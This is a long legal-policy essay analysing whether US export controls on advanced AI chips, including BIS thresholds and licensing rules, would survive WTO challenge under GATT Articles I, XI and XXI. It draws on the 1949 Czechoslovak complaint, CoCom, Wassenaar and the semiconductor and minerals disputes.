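# Whether Export Controls on AI Chips and Models Can Survive International Trade Law

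## The chip controls and the trade rules they meet

Export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before shipping the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or buyers. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022 through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose treaty on trade in goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids most restrictions on exports but has an exception for national security. Three-person panels are the first to hear WTO disputes, and none has yet applied that exception to an export control.

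Whether the controls can survive trade law depends on whether a panel would find them lawful and whether the United States would change them if it lost. These are separate questions, because a government can keep a measure after losing a case, or give up in negotiations a measure that a panel would have upheld.

### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each type of controlled item a classification number on the Commerce Control List, and the number determines which destinations require a licence. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that China, in its pending WTO complaint, counts about 2,800 items on the list, compared with about 1,800 under multilateral agreements. AI processors fall under entry 3A090, whose full text appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced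 Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

Entry 3A090 covers chips by their computing power, not by name. The measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. In practice, TPP is the speed on the chip's datasheet in teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) times the number of bits in each input.

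The US company Nvidia advertises a speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits for its H200 data-centre processor, but that figure is for calculations that use sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. BIS counts only dense calculations, which halves the speed to 989.5 teraFLOPS. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The strictest category, 3A090.a, begins at 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that.

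A second test stops chipmakers from avoiding the controls by splitting a big processor into small ones. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under 3A090.a if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. If an H200 were cut into four, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main threshold, but its density would still be about 19, so it would need a licence. Category 3A090.b covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips. Chips for other markets fall outside both categories if their TPP is under 4,800.

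An exporter must apply to BIS for a licence to supply a 3A090 chip to a Chinese customer. The licence requirement also covers buyers elsewhere if they, or their ultimate parent companies, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this rule in guidance after companies asked whether it still applied.

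For most of the period since 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened this policy in January 2026. BIS now decides case by case on exports from the United States to users in China and Macau if the chips have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, as the H200 does. Applicants must certify that the sales will not delay orders from US customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers receive. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before they are exported. More powerful chips still face the presumption of denial.

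The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and other parties that US officials regard as security concerns. Exporters need a licence to send them goods that could otherwise be exported without one. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It then suspended the change for a year, and the suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 unless BIS prolongs it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

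The controls would achieve little if they covered only exports from the United States, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends them to goods that companies make abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan on American machines can need a US licence before it is shipped to Shenzhen, even if it never enters the United States.

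The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built the system in stages. Its rule of 7 October 2022 created the controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued in October 2023 and in force from 17 November, simplified the performance thresholds and extended the controls to more countries. BIS then issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) and a companion rule, both effective on 2 December 2024. According to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, this package added entry 3A090.c, which covers the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors, and a designation for certain companies on the Entity List.

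The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to give companies headquartered in China more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, the equivalent of about 758 H200s. The rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round the limits on physical shipments, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In the same rule, BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had never enforced, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

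The reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given for the controls matter to the legal case because China and the United States would each emphasize a different one. In the 2023 rule, BIS wrote that advanced chips help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, partly because AI models can improve their design. US lawyers would rely on this rationale. BIS also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which US national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, and China's lawyers would draw attention to that.

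### What GATT forbids

Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I:1, a member that grants an advantage to a product bound for one country must grant it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product bound for any other member. The rule expressly covers "rules and formalities" connected with exportation. The chip controls seem to plainly depart from it. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter needed no licence to ship a 3A090 chip to a British company in Britain, could expect approval for a Saudi company in Saudi Arabia, and could expect refusal for China. Article I:1 is harder to apply where the licence depends on the buyer's headquarters, because it compares the countries for which products are bound, and a chip for a data centre in Frankfurt is bound for Germany wherever the buyer is headquartered.

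Jaffe doubts that the claim would succeed, because it has no precedent. Governments have coordinated export controls for as long as GATT has existed, and no ruling has condemned such a control under Article I. But the lack of such a ruling is weak evidence because, as he also notes, governments have been reluctant to litigate anything done in the name of security, so panels have had few chances to rule.

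Article XI:1 is the bigger problem for the United States. It forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports to other members, except through "duties, taxes or other charges", whether they use quotas, "export licences or other measures". Jaffe suggests the United States could reply that the drafters meant licences used to allocate quotas, not those used for security controls. But in 1999 a panel in a dispute over India's import restrictions found that a discretionary licensing requirement is itself a restriction under Article XI:1. That finding would likely cover licences that officials presume they will refuse, since these are highly discretionary.

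WTO practice also counts against the narrow reading. In 2012 members agreed to notify all their quantitative restrictions, on exports as well as imports, and to give a WTO justification for each. WTO guidance lists nuclear material and weapons among the goods members commonly restrict, and the security exception among the possible justifications. Listing that exception makes sense only if Article XI:1 covers security restrictions. Jaffe knows of no US notification of the chip controls.

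He still calls the question of breach a close one. On Article XI:1, that seems generous to the United States. GATT's security exception covers traffic in arms, which governments have always controlled by licence, and the exception would have little purpose if security licences were not restrictions. It is less clear whether Article XI:1 covers the foreign direct product rule. The article's text is not limited to exports from a member's own territory, but nobody has established that it applies when one member vetoes another's exports.

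### The security exception, clause by clause

The three paragraphs of Article XXI set out exceptions to all GATT obligations, so a measure within their terms is lawful even if it would otherwise breach Article I or XI.

Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. The United States could therefore withhold intelligence about how the Chinese military obtains chips, but it would then have less evidence to show a panel.

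Paragraph (b) carries nearly all the weight. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", and then lists three settings for such action:

- (i) action relating to fissionable materials, such as uranium and plutonium, or the materials from which they come;
- (ii) action relating to traffic in "arms, ammunition and implements of war", and to traffic in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
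- (iii) action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Lawyers have argued most over how much the words "which it considers" leave to the member's own judgment. On a narrow reading, the member judges only whether its action is necessary, or perhaps also what its essential security interests are, and a panel decides for itself whether one of the three settings exists. On the broad reading, which the United States has long defended, the words apply to everything after them, so the exception is entirely self-judging and a panel can only record that a member has invoked it. The broad reading has some grammatical appeal, since the three settings complete the sentence that "which it considers" begins. But it makes the list of settings pointless, because the drafters could have stopped at "essential security interests" if they had wanted each government to decide the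 whole matter alone. Panels have sided with the narrow reading since 2019.

For chips, the more promising ground is (ii), the military supply clause, though the meaning of two other phrases is in doubt. "Relating to" requires some link between the control and military traffic, without specifying how close. A panel in 2019 suggested that the words require a connection between the measure's ends and its means, which Jaffe thinks the United States could show fairly easily. "For the purpose of supplying" is harder for the United States to satisfy, because it is unclear whose purpose counts. A Chinese internet company that buys processors to run a chatbot does not intend to equip an army, even if the army later rents the machines. The word "indirectly" helps the United States justify controls on resale and diversion, but it helps less with a control that covers every buyer in a country because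 some of them might pass chips on.

Kentaro Ikeda, in a 2021 article that Jaffe finds persuasive, proposed a test based on how likely the item is to reach a military establishment, how sensitive and widely used it is, and whether the country imposing the control is involved in military tension. Ikeda would treat a semiconductor with military-grade specifications as a possible implement of war. A panel would need evidence of where an ordinary commercial chip, however powerful, was likely to end up. No panel has adopted this test or any other for the clause.

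The emergency clause, (iii), requires the action to be taken during an "emergency in international relations", which GATT does not define. A long technological rivalry between two countries that trade heavily with each other is not obviously one.

Paragraph (c) permits action under a member's United Nations Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. It protects sanctions that the Security Council orders. The Council has not ordered a chip embargo on China, and China could veto one.

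GATT covers only goods. The chip controls also restrict technology transfer and technical work by Americans for Chinese chipmakers, so China has also invoked the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) and the agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). Each has a parallel security exception, in GATS Article XIV *bis* and TRIPS Article 73. China's complaint also cites the Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures (TRIMS), which bars investment measures inconsistent with GATT Article XI and adopts GATT's exceptions, including Article XXI.

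### From complaint to retaliation

A WTO panel normally decides whether a measure breaches a treaty obligation before it considers any exception. The complaining member must prove the breach but not lost trade, because WTO rules presume that a violation causes harm. If it succeeds, the defending member must show that an exception applies. A panel in 2019 considered the security exception first, but later panels returned to the normal order. When a panel starts with breach, a government that successfully invokes an exception is still left with a finding on record that its controls would be unlawful without it.

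A case begins with consultations, in which the two governments try to settle. If they don't settle within 60 days, the complainant may ask for a panel. The defending member can delay the first request but not the second, because the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, must then create a panel unless they all agree not to. China requested consultations over the chip controls in December 2022 but had not asked for a panel when Jaffe wrote.

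The panel hears both sides and issues a report, which becomes binding only if the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Adoption is almost automatic, since only a consensus against the report, including the winning party, can stop it. Either party can interrupt this process by appealing points of law to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments to it.

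Once the Dispute Settlement Body has adopted a ruling, the losing member must bring its measure into compliance, usually within about 15 months. The WTO cannot fine it, strike down its law or award damages for past harm. If the loser does not comply and the parties do not agree on compensation, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods, up to a value equivalent to the harm. Arbitrators settle disputes over the amount. When the measure is an import tariff, they can start from the complainant's lost sales. An export control deprives the complainant of purchases, and the price of the chips it could not buy may be a poor measure of the harm from going without them.

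## The 1949 Czechoslovak complaint, CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States first defended its export controls under Article XXI in 1949, when communist Czechoslovakia complained, and it won by 17 votes to 1. Western governments later coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris, and then through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and almost nobody challenged them under GATT. This history is the best evidence for the view that trade law does not constrain security controls, but GATT members gave no reasons for their 1949 decision, and for most of the Cold War the countries that CoCom targeted had little chance of bringing a case.

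### The complaint

Before and during the Second World War, Congress gave the president temporary powers to control exports. It extended them several times until it passed the Export Control Act in 1949, according to a history by the US National Academies. By then the United States was using the controls against the Soviet bloc. A Commerce Department schedule of October 1948 divided foreign countries into groups, according to the *Article XXI* entry in the WTO's database of GATT disputes. Exporters could ship freely to some groups but needed licences for others. In January 1949 a senior Commerce official told a congressional committee that, apart from goods in short supply, the department was licensing shipments to Western Europe "fairly freely" but had "carefully restricted" those to Eastern Europe.

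Czechoslovakia helped negotiate GATT in 1947, a few months before its communists took power. It raised the controls with the United States in December 1948, and in May 1949 it asked the other GATT members for a ruling. GATT did not yet use panels, so the members heard the case themselves, meeting as the Contracting Parties in Annecy, France.

Czechoslovakia mainly claimed that a country breaks Article I if it requires licences for some destinations and not for others. It also cited Article XIII, under which members must apply quotas and similar restrictions evenly, and accused the United States of misusing the military supply clause. A US official had strengthened this last argument by telling the United Nations in November 1948 that the controls were meant to keep from Eastern Europe anything that would add significantly to the region's "military potential". That goes well beyond supplying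 a military establishment, since almost any industry adds to a country's military potential. The Czechoslovak delegate, Zdeněk Augenthaler, warned in a speech that "practically everything may be a possible element of war" (Kho, McNamara and colleagues, *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, 2024).

The members debated the case on 8 June. According to GATT's *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949), Augenthaler complained that Washington had stretched the term "war material" until "no one knew what it really covered". He also predicted that governments would use the security exception to restrict imports, arguing that dependence on foreign suppliers made them less secure. The United States made much the same argument for its steel tariffs in 2018.

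The US delegate, John Evans, replied that the controls affected only 200 of some 3,000 groups of goods. He said that Washington did not want to refuse licences for peaceful uses, and that exporters could appeal refusals to a board. Augenthaler objected that only American exporters could appeal, and that they often preferred not to annoy the officials who licensed them. Evans also argued that Article I did not require the same formalities for every country when a restriction served security.

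The United States also relied on paragraph (a) of Article XXI. It provided much of the detail Czechoslovakia requested about the licensing system but withheld the rest as security information, according to a guide to GATT practice in the Congressional Record (1995). Czechoslovakia therefore had to argue about the breadth of the controls without knowing which goods US officials considered most strategic.

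Other delegates backed the United States for different reasons. Cuba's delegate said he knew from experience that US licensing officials were strict and hard to convince, but that this proved nothing against them. He added that nobody needed to decide the Article I question because Article XXI overrode it. Pakistan's delegate agreed that only Article XXI mattered, but he found the information "contradictory and too scanty" for a sweeping decision and wanted the two governments to settle the matter through diplomacy. The British delegate thought the US action seemed justified because every country must be the final judge of questions about its own security. He also urged members not to undermine GATT.

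The chairman, Dana Wilgress of Canada, asked members whether the United States had failed to carry out its obligations. He declined to ask whether the US rules conformed to Article I, since the United States was relying on exceptions to it. Seventeen members voted no, including the United States. Only Czechoslovakia voted yes. India, Lebanon and Syria abstained, and two members were absent. China voted with the United States, but its delegate represented the Nationalist government, which lost the mainland to the communists later that year.

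### What the vote left open

The decision is a single sentence rejecting Czechoslovakia's contention. Kho and colleagues describe the vote as a refusal to send the case to a panel, but GATT's record shows that the members voted on the complaint itself, so they decided that the United States had not broken its obligations. Wilgress's wording of the question also somewhat supports the idea that Article XXI can excuse discrimination that Article I would otherwise forbid.

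The vote is much weaker evidence that the exception is self-judging. Britain came close to that position, but Pakistan's delegate said he voted no because Czechoslovakia had not proved its charge and the common law presumes innocence. If the United States' own assertion had been enough, proof would not have mattered. Nobody can tell which view the other members held, and several of them, including France, the Netherlands and Norway, were receiving Marshall Plan aid from the United States.

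Pakistan's delegate remarked in the debate that the United States, as a pioneer of GATT, would not have seen fit to violate an article as fundamental as Article I. Jaffe also suggests this could mean that Article I has an unwritten exception for security controls, though he finds the delegate's position muddled. The remark sounds more like a diplomatic courtesy, and the delegate went on to say that members should examine the case under Article XXI alone.

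For the chip controls, the biggest gap in the 1949 case is that Czechoslovakia made no claim under Article XI:1. The members therefore had no reason to consider what is now China's best argument, that a licence requirement is a forbidden restriction on exports.

Augenthaler's reading of the military supply clause was also closer to the clause's original purpose than the vote suggests. Pinchis-Paulsen's *The Making of the GATT Security Exception* traces the clause to a 1946 argument inside the US government. Military officials wanted to be free to stop any shipment of raw materials, manufactured goods or technology to Russia, whether or not war threatened. Clair Wilcox of the State Department objected that other countries would use such a broad exception to escape their own commitments. He offered narrower wording on goods carried "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". By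 his account, it covered only specific shipments ultimately meant to supply the military, even if they went through private hands. The example was scrap metal bound for Japan's military before the war.

On that reading, a ban on selling powerful chips to anyone in China would be too broad. But a panel might give Wilcox's explanation little weight, because he offered it to American colleagues, not to the governments that later agreed to the text, and because the final version added the words "directly or indirectly".

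Augenthaler told the meeting that his government did not regard the decision as legally valid and would feel free to protect its own interests. Trade relations soon collapsed. By September 1951 Czechoslovakia was complaining that the United States refused all export licences, according to a State Department telegram from Geneva, *The United States (GATT) Delegation to the Secretary of State* (1951). That month the GATT members declared the two countries free to suspend their obligations to each other.

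### Later GATT practice

GATT members did not agree on the meaning of the exception in the following decades either. In 1982 the European Community, Canada and Australia restricted imports from Argentina during the Falklands War. The Community argued that it did not have to notify other members of the restrictions or justify them, while Argentina argued that it had to do both. GATT's *Decision Concerning Article XXI of the General Agreement* (1982) did not settle the question. Members were to inform each other of security measures "to the fullest extent possible", and those affected kept "their full rights" under GATT, which presumably included the right to complain. The decision also mentioned a possible formal interpretation of Article XXI, but members never adopted one.

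When the United States banned all trade with Nicaragua in 1985, it accepted a GATT panel only on condition that the panel could not examine whether the emergency clause justified the ban. The panel's report, *United States – Trade Measures Affecting Nicaragua* (1986), therefore found the United States neither in compliance with GATT nor in breach of it. The panel also saw no useful remedy, because the United States had already stopped trade in both directions and Nicaragua had none left to restrict in retaliation. It asked how members could prevent abuse of the clause if each was the only judge of its own case. The United States blocked adoption of the report.

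### How CoCom controlled dual-use goods

In November 1949, five months after the vote in Annecy, the United States and its allies agreed to create the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty and met in secret, but Washington could enforce cooperation through the Battle Act of 1951, which let it cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Stassen (1954), who administered the Act, argued that the kinds of goods traded and the terms of sale were better measures of the policy than the amount of East-West trade.

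CoCom's members kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and had to agree unanimously on what went on them. A government that wanted to approve the sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc or China could ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could veto. Governments could approve sales of less sensitive items themselves and report them to the other members.

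Computers were especially difficult to control in this way. CoCom set limits on their performance, much as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now does for AI chips, but had to keep raising them as ordinary machines caught up. On the 1991 list, the controls began at 12.5 million theoretical operations per second. Desktop computers passed that within about two years. By early 2002, eight years after CoCom closed, the US limit for most civilian sales to Russia and China was 190 billion, about 15,000 times higher. Such limits are hard to reconcile with the military supply clause, which depends on where the goods are going, because they are based on how far ahead the exporting countries want to stay.

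The best-known breach of CoCom's rules took place between 1982 and 1984, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had obtained its export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model. US officials said the sale had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, though Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter. Japan prosecuted two of the company's managers, and in 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

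An import ban needs a justification under Article XI, just as an export ban does. When Congress debated such penalties in 1983, US lawyers concluded in an analysis, also in the Congressional Record, that GATT's exceptions could cover reasonable import bans on companies that broke security controls. They advised the government not to "debase the national security standard", because other countries might then copy the tactic against American goods. Japan never challenged the Toshiba ban under GATT.

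The allies had a more serious quarrel in 1982, over a measure much like today's foreign direct product rule. President Reagan had restricted exports of US equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline from Siberia. In June he extended the controls to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. France then ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver the pipeline compressors it had built. The subsidiary faced French penalties if it refused, but obeying would expose its parent company to US penalties. European governments protested that Washington had no authority over companies established in Europe. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November, without a GATT ruling.

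### Why CoCom and GATT seldom collided

In both disputes, the governments were allies and preferred to bargain. The main targets of the controls could not have filed a complaint, because neither the Soviet Union nor the People's Republic of China belonged to GATT. Poland, Romania and Hungary joined between 1967 and 1973, but they had little to gain from a complaint because a defendant could block a panel or, as the United States did in the Nicaragua case, the adoption of its report.

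Jaffe's point that governments have coordinated export controls for as long as GATT has existed seems weaker given who was in a position to object. Czechoslovakia objected almost at once, and two years later it had lost its GATT rights against the United States. Now China and Russia are WTO members, having joined in 2001 and 2012, and a defendant can no longer prevent a panel from hearing a case.

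### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and is named after the Dutch town where governments negotiated it. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Its founding document provides that the arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states and will not impede genuine civilian trade.

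Wassenaar's members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use items, publish them, and write them into their own laws. Each government decides whether to approve its own exports. Members report some of their refusals, and a government that approves essentially the same sale soon after another member has refused it is expected to tell the others. Unlike in CoCom, no member can veto another's exports.

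The controls also leave out much software and technology that is already widely available. Software is exempt if it is in the public domain, meaning that anyone who has it may pass it on freely. Mass-market software is exempt if shops sell it to the general public without restriction and buyers can install it without much help from the supplier. Encryption software has separate rules. Published technology and basic scientific research are also exempt. These exemptions are practical, because a licence requirement can do little to keep a foreign army from getting something that anyone can buy or download.

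### Why membership is not a defence

The United States could not defend the chip controls at the WTO by citing its membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement. It adopted the performance thresholds for AI chips on its own. Even a control that follows the Wassenaar lists exactly needs a justification under the WTO agreements, and members must give one when they notify a restriction. Wassenaar is a political arrangement without a treaty, and China has never accepted its lists.

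Paragraph (c) of Article XXI does cover obligations from outside trade law, but only those under the United Nations Charter. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 is the most plausible source of one. It requires every state to control exports of materials that could help others make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and defines these materials broadly enough to include items on national control lists. BIS has argued that advanced chips help China develop weapons of mass destruction, so US lawyers could present the controls as carrying out the resolution.

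The argument would probably fail. The Council was mainly concerned with terrorists and other non-state groups. Its resolution required "appropriate effective" controls but did not tell states to refuse sales to an entire country, let alone one that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear power. In the WTO complaint that Jaffe analyses, China itself cites the resolution, along with the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as a source of the internationally recognised controls that the US list far exceeds.

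Regime lists can still be useful evidence. Wassenaar's members choose dual-use items partly for their importance to military capabilities, so an item's presence on the list supports a claim that armies want it. A listing also helps to rebut the suspicion of disguised protectionism, which *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* identifies as a common concern about controls on such goods. Forty-two governments with competing industries are less likely than a single government to adopt a list that protects one country's companies. But a listing cannot show that a particular buyer is supplying an army, and the military supply clause seems to require something like that.

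### Controls without Wassenaar

Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia can block new entries, which has become a serious obstacle since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its allies have increasingly added matching items to their national lists instead. In September 2024 BIS introduced controls on quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment and other items, with a licence exemption for exports to countries with equivalent controls. In 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology and chipmaking equipment to the EU's common list, although Wassenaar's members had not agreed on them.

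Such coordination gives a government some evidence that others share its security concerns. But the US exemption raises a problem under Article I:1, which requires members to extend advantages "unconditionally". The exemption gives a country easier access to American goods if it adopts controls like those of the United States. A country that declines could argue that the article forbids this condition.

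The Netherlands and Japan had already restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, after talks with the United States. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence to export certain equipment outside the EU, including the more advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of these machines. Japan's rule took effect on 23 July and covers 23 types of equipment. Neither rule names China, and both governments said they were not targeting a particular country.

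This neutral drafting could help under Article I, though more for the Netherlands than for Japan. The Dutch rule imposes the same licence requirement on every destination outside the EU. Japan's rule also applies everywhere, but exporters can use simpler procedures for 42 countries and regions, not including China. This advantage depends on the destination, so China could base a claim on the rule itself.

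China would need to show that the Netherlands discriminates in practice. In a 2000 ruling on Canada's treatment of imported cars, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that Article I covers such discrimination. China could compare how the Netherlands treats license applications for exports to Chinese chipmakers with how it treats those for Taiwanese or South Korean ones. But governments rarely publish individual licensing decisions, and the Netherlands could rely on paragraph (a) to withhold its own, as the United States withheld information in 1949.

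A breach of Article XI:1, by contrast, does not require discrimination. A discretionary licence requirement restricts exports even when it applies to every country. Applying it worldwide may even enlarge the breach, since it then covers sales to friendly countries too.

Neutrality can also weaken a defence under the security exception. To use the emergency clause, a government has to identify an emergency in international relations, and this is harder if it has insisted that its rule does not target any particular country. If China sued, the Netherlands and Japan would probably have to rely on the military supply clause and explain why it covers machines that mostly make chips for civilian customers.

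## Three disputes over export restrictions on chips and minerals

China's case against the chip controls depends mainly on Article XI:1, and the United States needs a security defence only if China proves a breach. No panel has decided whether a security licence breaches the article. But panels have ruled on other kinds of licence, including in disputes over Japanese memory chips and Chinese minerals, and their reasoning gives little basis for treating security licences differently. A dispute over Japan's controls on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea could have settled the question, but South Korea withdrew its complaint.

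### Japan's memory chips

Japan's semiconductor exports passed those of the United States in 1981. By 1985 Micron, Intel and other American companies were accusing Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. In a September 1986 deal, Washington suspended its anti-dumping cases, and Tokyo promised to encourage purchases of foreign chips and to monitor the costs and export prices of Japanese ones. The monitoring also covered sales to countries other than the United States, which the European Economic Community (EEC) challenged under GATT. The resulting panel report, *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), is the closest thing to a ruling on export licences for chips.

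Japan monitored prices through a licensing system it had created to enforce CoCom's controls. From November 1986, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) checked exporters' prices before issuing licences. In January 1987, it began requiring licences for shipments worth more than 50,000 yen (a few hundred dollars at the time), down from 1 million yen. Applications almost doubled, and some took several months to process. MITI also asked companies not to sell below cost and issued demand forecasts to persuade them to make fewer chips.

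Buyers in other countries complained. Singapore told the panel that its companies were waiting up to three months for supplies that used to arrive in four to six weeks, and that the price of memory chips had risen from $1.80 to $2.70. Japan replied that it was only watching prices. It said that its requests had no legal force and that MITI had never refused a licence because a price was too low.

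The panel rejected this defence. Article XI:1 refers to "measures", not laws, so the panel held that a government's informal request can breach it if companies have enough reason to comply and the restriction depends essentially on government action. Some of the evidence came from Japan itself, which had reported in April 1987, trying to satisfy Washington, that it was using "administrative guidance" to cut production and had tightened its export licensing.

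The finding on delays matters more for the US controls. GATT members had already accepted that a licence is not a restriction if officials grant it automatically, and that a licence issued on the fifth working day after the application could count as automatic. Those decisions concerned imports, but the panel saw no reason to treat exports differently. The panel found that Japan's delays of up to three months made its licensing non-automatic and therefore a restriction. The EEC did not have to show that Japan had refused anyone a licence, or even that the delays had reduced trade. The price data were unclear, and the panel noted only "some evidence" that prices had risen.

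By that standard, a presumption that officials will refuse a licence would easily count as a restriction. But the EEC had asked the panel to examine only the delays that price monitoring added to the licensing system, not the CoCom controls themselves. It had good reason not to challenge those controls, since every EEC country except Ireland belonged to CoCom and licensed exports in much the same way.

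The panel also declined to decide whether Japan had broken the most-favoured-nation rule by monitoring sales to some countries and not others. It reasoned that if a measure breaches GATT even when a government applies it evenly, discrimination no longer matters. A panel on the chip controls could reason the same way and leave China's less certain claim under Article I undecided.

Japan did not block the report, and the members adopted it on 4 May 1988. Japan had already separated price checks from licensing in November 1987, so the licensing office no longer had to wait for them. In March 1989 it told the other members that it would collect price data only after export, as Raghavan (1989) reported in *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*. Japan changed its procedures in response to the ruling but kept its deal with the United States.

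### China's minerals

In 2009 the United States, the European Union and Mexico challenged the quotas, duties, licences and minimum prices that China used to restrict exports of nine raw materials, including bauxite, magnesium and zinc. A panel ruled mostly against China in 2011, and the WTO's appeal report, *China – Measures Related to the Exportation of Various Raw Materials* (2012), upheld the main findings on quotas and duties. The United States, the EU and Japan then brought a similar case over tungsten, molybdenum and rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. They won in 2014.

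An export quota plainly breaches Article XI:1, so the parties in both cases argued about exceptions. China defended its quota on one kind of bauxite under Article XI:2(a), which allows temporary export restrictions to prevent or relieve "critical shortages" of food or other essential products. The Appellate Body held that such a restriction must last for a limited time and meet a passing need, and that the shortage must be decisively important, close to a crisis. China's quota did not qualify because the panel had found every sign that it would last until the bauxite ran out.

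The United States could try to invoke the same exception, because BIS requires companies that sell H200s to China to certify that they will not delay American customers' orders. It would have to show much more than long waits for processors.

China also argued that it was conserving its resources. Article XX(g) of GATT permits measures that relate to conserving exhaustible natural resources if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. Without that condition, a country could claim to be conserving a mineral while its own factories used everything foreigners were not allowed to buy. The first panel found that China had not shown that its bauxite quota related to conservation or worked together with domestic restrictions. In the rare earths case, the panel found that the quotas served industrial policy by securing supplies for Chinese manufacturers.

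China's health defence under Article XX(b) failed too. China argued that limiting exports of coke and silicon carbide would reduce the pollution from producing them, but the panel was not persuaded that the quotas were necessary for that purpose.

These defences do not carry over directly to chips. The security exception does not require governments to restrict domestic use, so the United States can deny processors to Chinese companies without limiting American purchases. But both panels checked whether a government's restrictions worked in a way that matched its stated aim, and China would want a panel to do the same with the chip controls.

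### China's extra promises

GATT generally permits export duties, but China gave up most of that freedom when it joined the WTO in 2001. Paragraph 11.3 of its accession protocol, which sets the terms of its membership, requires China to eliminate export taxes, except for taxes on products listed in an annex and certain fees that GATT allows. Most of the duties at issue were on products outside the annex.

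China tried to justify several of the duties under Article XX, as it had the quotas. The Appellate Body ruled that it could not, because Article XX excuses breaches of GATT and nothing in paragraph 11.3 extends it to this promise. *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, contrasts paragraph 11.3 with paragraph 5.1 of the protocol, which expressly preserves China's right to regulate trade in line with WTO rules. Because of that wording, China could use Article XX to defend a breach of paragraph 5.1.

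In the rare earths case, China asked the panel to reconsider whether Article XX could justify its export duties, and lost again. Even if Article XX had been available, China would have had trouble. Bond and Trachtman suggest in *China–Rare Earths* that China defended the duties on health grounds because no domestic restriction accompanied them, which ruled out the conservation defence.

Bronckers and Maskus (2014) welcomed the limits on export restrictions but criticised the ruling on the protocol. They called it "deplorable" to assume that states can sign away their right to pursue policies such as environmental protection. The criticism has some force, since other WTO members can still tax exports for environmental reasons and China mostly cannot. But China had negotiated a specific list of exceptions, and the judges would have had to add an exception that was not on it.

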